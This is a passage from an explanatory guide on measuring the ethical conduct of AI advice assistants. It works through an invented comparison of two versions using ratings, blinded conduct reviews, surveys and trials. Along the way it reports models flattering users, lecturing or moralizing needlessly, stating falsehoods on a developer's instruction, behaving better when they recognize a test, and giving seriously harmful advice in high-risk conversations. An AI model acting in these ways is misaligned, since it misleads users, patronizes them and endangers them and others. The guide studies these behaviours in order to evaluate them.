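Someone also has to choose the criteria, and that choice reflects their values. A reviewer who prizes family loyalty might want the chatbot to urge the woman to apologize, while one who prizes frankness might not. A thumbs-up has the same problem, because it relies on the user's values without stating them. Written criteria at least let critics see what the evaluator counted and recalculate the result with different weights. If version B beats version A under every reasonable set of weights, the disagreement about values doesn't affect the choice between them. Critics can't recalculate the result when a company publishes only a total. Companies also have an interest in how their own models score. OpenAI tests its models against its own safety policies, and Anthropic used Claude models to play the users and judge the replies in its audit. Outside evaluators should be able to write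 some of the criteria and read some of the conversations.

AI graders may share users' bias toward long, warm and agreeable replies, because developers train many of them on people's preferences. They don't simply copy users, since they scored ethical refusals in Chatbot Arena much more favorably than users did, but a different bias isn't necessarily better. An evaluator can test for flattery by giving the grader pairs of replies with the same advice, one of which adds compliments. A fair grader should score them equally, unless the criteria mention tone. It should also prefer a balanced reply to one that wrongly takes the user's side. These tests catch only the biases that evaluators think to look for, and the people who check the grader may also favor flattering replies.

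Overruling a contented user, such as the would-be painter, can also be paternalistic. Reviewers should therefore see what the user wanted and judge whether the assistant gave accurate information and left the decision to the user. They can also mark an assistant down for lecturing. Anthropic's audit includes a score for "wet blanket" behavior, meaning replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

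Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than Mythos 5, but also less warm and more discouraging. Anthropic reported a similar pattern for Claude Sonnet 5, which was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more discouraging or moralizing. An evaluator who measures only flattery or only lecturing could easily miss the other, though two models are too few to prove that reducing flattery causes lecturing. If a user knows the relevant facts, is still content months later and has harmed nobody, a reviewer would need a very good reason to say that the assistant served him badly.

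### Matching the measure to the claim

The same model can do well on one test of an ethical quality and badly on another. In Anthropic's audit, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models, but more willing than recent Claude models to state something it knew to be false when a developer told it to and the lie seemed fairly harmless. An evaluator therefore needs to know exactly what a claim covers before choosing how to test it.

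| Ethical claim | Best measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is honest | Questions with known answers, including some where instructions or a hopeful user encourage a false one | Misleading omissions, and better behavior when the model recognizes a test |
| It leaves users better off | Outcome measures for people randomly assigned to different versions | Rare harms, and effects that appear after the study ends |
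| It respects users' choices | Scripted users with stated goals, and reviewers who look for pressure, hidden aims and lecturing | Gradual influence over months of use |
| It doesn't harm other people | Review of random and high-risk conversations by people in the third party's position | Facts the user left out, and harms that build up across many conversations |

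## A worked evaluation of two versions of an advice assistant

A company has two versions of an assistant that advises people about family, work, money and housing, and it can release only one. The company, the versions and their figures are invented, but some of the planning figures come from published studies. The company assigned users to the versions at random, and each version has had 4 million conversations. Users rated 5% of these, or 200,000 per version. Version A got a thumbs-up in 82% of its rated conversations and version B in 78%. The product manager wants to release A and announce that it treats people better.

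### What the four-point lead establishes

The first thing to rule out is chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference between two versions, which for thumbs ratings is:

SE = √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200,000 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 200,000) ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so A's lead is between 3.75 and 4.25 points. This treats every rating as independent, although one enthusiastic user may have rated 50 conversations. Miller found that accounting for related questions on one reading test tripled the standard error. Tripling it here would still leave A ahead by at least 3.3 points.

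The lead is real, but it only shows which version better pleased the people who gave ratings. They rated 5% of conversations, so if B would have led by just 0.21 points in the other 95%, the two versions would be equal overall.

The team then works through the six checks. It replaces "treats people better" with the testable claim that people are less likely, a month later, to regret following the advice, and that the assistant seldom encourages anything that could seriously harm them or someone else. Most users rate within a minute, too soon to regret anything. To measure the effect of pleasantness, the team randomly shows users B's advice in either B's wording or A's warmer tone and collects 10,000 ratings of each. The warmer tone raises approval from 78% to 81%, an increase of 3 points (interval 1.9 to 4.1). Tone alone could therefore explain anywhere from about half of A's lead to all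 of it.

The team reads 200 conversations and finds that 120 could affect someone other than the user. Even with 200,000 ratings per version, the averages would probably not reveal a serious harm that affected fewer than one user in 220. The team needs other evidence, so it plans a conduct review, a delayed survey and a four-week trial.

### Writing the decision rule before the results

If the team decided what counted as unacceptable only after seeing the results, it would be tempted to excuse whatever its favorite version had done. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides in advance which measures a change should improve and which are "guardrails" that must not get worse by more than a fixed margin. A change has to pass every guardrail, however much it improves something else.

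The team writes a similar rule:

| Order | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1. Serious harm | Reject a version unless its rate of serious failures in high-risk conversations is below 4%, including the upper end of the 95% interval |
| 2. Later outcomes | Reject a version if the survey or the trial clearly shows that it leaves users worse off than the other |
| 3. Ratings | Of the versions that remain, release the one users rate higher |

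The 4% limit is a moral judgment about how much risk is tolerable, so it can't be calculated. A stricter limit requires reviewing more conversations, because even if a review of n conversations finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of 20,000 real mental health conversations with an AI, used this formula for the rate at which its safety checks missed a risk. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations, which makes 3/n equal to 0.5%.

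Adding standards also raises the chance of rejecting a good version. If a version deserves to pass three independent tests and has an 80% chance of passing each, it will pass all three only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Schultzberg and colleagues therefore advise planning larger samples when a change has to pass several tests. They also check that the experiment worked, for example that the groups are close to their planned sizes. If a planned 50–50 split comes out as 52–48 among millions of users, something has gone wrong with the assignment.

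### Reweighting the conduct review

For each version, reviewers read 1,000 random conversations and another 500 high-risk ones, without knowing which version wrote the replies. About 5% of conversations are high-risk, meaning that the user's first message mentions things like violence, medication or self-harm. The team uses the first message because the assistant hasn't replied yet, so neither version can influence which conversations count as high-risk.

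The 1,000 random conversations include 50 high-risk ones. The team adds these to the other 500, so each version has 550 high-risk conversations and 950 others.

| Serious failures (invented) | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk conversations | 44 of 550 (8.0%) | 11 of 550 (2.0%) |
| Other conversations | 5 of 950 (0.5%) | 3 of 950 (0.3%) |
| All reviewed, unweighted | 49 of 1,500 (3.3%) | 14 of 1,500 (0.9%) |
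| Reweighted to all conversations | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The last row weights each group by its share of real use. For A, this gives 0.05 × 8.0% + 0.95 × 0.53%, or 0.9%, less than a third of the unweighted figure. Reweighting also lowered the rate of major errors in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), from 6.9% in a sample chosen to contain many of them to 2.9% for the whole collection.

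B looks better overall, but the difference of 0.5 points has an interval from −0.1 to 1.1, so it could be due to chance. In high-risk conversations the difference is 6 points, with an interval from 3.4 to 8.6, which is clear evidence against A. The overall rate is less certain because it depends heavily on eight failures in ordinary conversations. Each ordinary conversation in the review represents 4,000 real ones, while each high-risk conversation represents about 364, so a mistaken verdict on an ordinary conversation changes the overall rate 11 times as much as one on a high-risk conversation.

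*Lumen-bench* (2026), which tests whether models carry out harmful requests, had this problem when it used 83 human verdicts to correct an AI judge's verdicts on 16,822 responses. The judge had labeled 95% of the responses harmful. The corrected estimate was 83%, but its interval ran from 69% to 93%.

When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones, as with the AI grader described earlier. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest guards against this when it estimates how often users see forbidden content. When a figure jumps, experts check the flagged items that affect it most. The team checks its eight ordinary failures in the same way and confirms all of them. This check can't find failures that the reviewers missed.

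The team also has to be careful about how it describes agreement between reviewers. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) reports that an AI's labels matched a person's 92.4% of the time, but warns that this figure applies to a sample chosen to include enough rare cases, not to conversations in general.

### Bounding the delayed survey for non-response

The team surveys 5,000 randomly chosen users of each version a month after their conversations. Only 40% answer, or 2,000 per version. Among these respondents, 24% of A's users and 18% of B's say they followed the advice and regret it. Respondents who didn't follow the advice stay in the total, so the comparison is still between the groups the company assigned at random.

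The difference is 6 points, with an interval from 3.5 to 8.5. But that interval covers only the luck of the draw and ignores the 60% who didn't answer. The usual approach is to assume that they resemble the people who did. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that this is rarely believable when an experiment has lost track of people, and recommends starting with the worst-case check described earlier, which assumes nothing about them:

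Lowest possible rate = share who answered × rate among them

Highest possible rate = lowest possible rate + share who did not answer

A's regret could be as low as 0.4 × 24%, or 9.6%, and as high as 69.6%. B's could be anywhere from 7.2% to 67.2%. A's regret could therefore be anywhere from 58 points lower than B's to 62 points higher. Surveying a million more people at the same response rate would not narrow this range. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that such worst-case bounds often include zero and are of little practical use when they do. With a gap of 6 points, more than 94% of users would have to answer before the bounds alone could show that B's regret is lower.

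A more useful calculation is how different the missing users would have to be to reverse the result. B's lead among those who answered contributes 0.4 × 6, or 2.4 points, to the overall comparison. This would be cancelled out if B's regret rate were 4 points higher than A's among the missing users, since 0.6 × 4 is also 2.4. A difference that size is plausible, so the first survey is only moderate evidence for B.

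The team therefore picks 400 non-responders per version at random and offers them $20 to answer. Three quarters accept, and 21% of A's users and 17% of B's report regret. These people stand for three quarters of the missing 60%, so only 15% of each group is still unaccounted for. The combined gap is now:

0.4 × (24 − 18) + 0.45 × (21 − 17) = 4.2 points

B's regret rate among the remaining 15% would have to be 28 points higher than A's to cancel this. Allowing for sampling error, a gap of 8 points might be enough, but that is still twice the gap needed before. For $12,000, the team has learned more than it would have from thousands of extra answers to the original survey.

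### Planning the four-week trial

The team needs to register one main outcome before the trial starts. General well-being would be a poor choice, because Luettgau and colleagues found almost no effect on it. A recent trial suggests a better choice.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had Americans discuss personal problems with a chatbot 12 times over three weeks. Those with a flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those with a neutral one, averaging 5.51 instead of 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They nevertheless found their conversations more helpful. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. Well-being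 did not differ between the chatbots here either.

The team chooses satisfaction with social interactions as its outcome and 0.2 standard deviations as the smallest difference worth detecting. The usual rule of thumb gives the number of people who must finish the trial:

n = 16 / 0.2² = 400 per version

About 16% of the chatbot users in Ibrahim's trial dropped out, so the team recruits 480 people per version to allow for similar losses. The rule of thumb for sample size gives only a minimum. For Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study of relationship advice, it would have given 178 people per group. They planned for 380 because they wanted a 90% chance, rather than the usual 80%, of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, and because they allowed for testing several outcomes.

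At the end, A's users are 0.08 standard deviations less satisfied than B's, with an interval from 0.22 lower to 0.06 higher, so the trial is inconclusive. In hindsight this isn't surprising, because A and B are much more alike than the chatbots Ibrahim and colleagues compared, one designed to flatter and one designed not to. To detect a difference of 0.08, the team would need 2,500 people per version to complete the trial.

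An inconclusive trial can still help with a decision. Manski objects to choosing treatments by significance tests because the tests don't account for how much people lose from each kind of mistake. He prefers the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. If we treat the interval as the full range of possibilities, which is a simplification, choosing A could leave users up to 0.22 standard deviations worse off, and choosing B up to 0.06. By that standard, the trial slightly favors B.

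### Deciding when the measures disagree

| Invented result | Version A | Version B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 82% | 78% | A |
| Serious failures, high-risk conversations | 8.0% (6.0 to 10.6) | 2.0% (1.1 to 3.5) | B |
| Regret after a month, first survey | 24% | 18% | B, probably |
| Social satisfaction after four weeks | 0.08 SD lower | 0.08 SD higher | Unclear |

The product manager suggests combining everything into one score, such as the approval rate minus the overall rate of serious failures. A would win, 81.1 to 77.6, because high-risk conversations are so rare that A's approval lead outweighs its failures in them. The versions would tie only if the team counted a serious failure as eight times as important as a lost thumbs-up. Someone could defend a weight of 8 or a weight of 1,000, so anyone who chose the weight after seeing the results could pick the winner.

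A's advantage is that, if unrated conversations were like rated ones, it would leave users pleased in 160,000 more of every 4 million conversations. But it would also produce about 12,000 additional serious failures in high-risk conversations, such as encouraging someone to confront a violent former partner alone. People often act on this kind of advice; Luettgau and colleagues found that participants followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. A slightly more pleasant conversation for one person doesn't make up for a serious injury to another, and under the rule the team can't trade one for the other.

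Under the rule, A fails the first standard and B passes it, so the company releases B. The survey results support that choice, but the company did not need them to make it. If neither version had passed, the company could have kept its old version, but only after checking that the old version did better on the same test.

Ratings are still useful for choosing between versions that pass review. The team knows that users prefer B's advice in a warmer tone, so it builds a warmer version and repeats the review in case the tone has changed the advice. Reviewers find 12 serious failures in 550 high-risk conversations (2.2%, interval 1.3% to 3.8%), and a new survey finds no clear increase in regret. Both forms of B have now passed, so the team goes by the ratings and releases the warmer one, which scores 81% and keeps most of what users liked about A.

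### When low ratings catch what reviewers missed

Two weeks later, approval among users in Ireland is 61%. They supply 2% of the ratings, so the overall average has dropped by less than half a point, but the team had decided in advance to break the results down by country. The comments show that the assistant has been quoting English housing law to Irish tenants, some of whom found out when they tried to use it. The reviewers, who all live in England, had read similar replies and marked them correct.

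The users are right to rate the advice low, because it contains a fault that the reviewers missed. The team corrects the advice and recruits an Irish reviewer, and approval recovers. This time the higher score is good evidence of a better assistant, because the tone hasn't changed and the users could see the fault for themselves.

Anthropic had a similar experience with its coding tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change in March 2026 that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made it keep clearing the reasoning for the rest of the session, so the model became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the company's own use of the tool. Anthropic credits users' reports with exposing this and two other faults, although it found the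 early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It had the same difficulty the year before, when, as Willison (2025) quotes, it admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting".

OpenAI made a related point after its flattering update, writing that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong."

### What the company can claim

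| The evidence supports | The evidence does not support |
|---|---|
| "Users gave a thumbs-up to 82% of the version A conversations they chose to rate, and 78% for version B." | "82% of users say version A treats them well." |
| "Reviewers found serious failures in 2% of version B's high-risk conversations (95% interval 1.1% to 3.5%), compared with 8% for version A." | "Version B is safe." |
| "In a survey a month later that 40% of users answered, 18% had followed version B's advice and regretted it, compared with 24% for version A." | "Fewer than one in five people regret following version B's advice." |
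| "A four-week trial did not establish whether the versions affect social satisfaction differently." | "A four-week trial found that version A does no harm." |

The claims about B describe the version the company tested first. Before the company makes the same claims about the warmer version, it should replace the figures with those for that version.

### A cheaper plan for a small team

Two people with two weeks can still write down a claim and a limit on serious harm before they start, even though they can't review 3,000 conversations or run a trial. They can then write 200 problems, many of them high-risk, and give each one to both versions. If two readers each judge all 400 replies, at three minutes per reply, the reading takes 40 hours in total.

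Using the same problems makes the comparison more precise, because neither version can get an easier set. Suppose A fails 24 of the 200 problems and B fails 10, including eight that both fail. A's failure rate is then 7 percentage points higher. The margin of error is 5.4 points if the team treats the two sets of replies as unrelated, but 4.0 if it compares them problem by problem, as Miller recommends. If the versions got different problems, each would need about 1.8 times as many for the same precision. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that does this kind of calculation. The team can also test its method by comparing two sets of replies from the same version, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. If that comparison shows a clear difference, something is probably wrong with the method.

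For real conversations, an AI grader can do most of the reading if people check part of its work. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), researchers reviewed 250 passages from British police logs and used what they found to correct an AI's labels on all 3,850. The share labeled "uncertain" fell from 17.3% to 5.7%. The intervals around the estimates stayed wide, especially for the rarer kinds of vulnerability, so this method is unlikely to give a small team precise rates of rare harm.

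The team could also pay 300 users of each version to answer one question about regret a month later. If 80% answered, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 10 points, which is enough to reveal a disaster but not the gap between A and B. The team should skip the trial and consult published trials of the behavior that worries it, such as flattery. Its claim would have to be narrower than the large company's: "On 200 test problems that we wrote ourselves, version B gave seriously harmful advice 10 times and version A 24 times."
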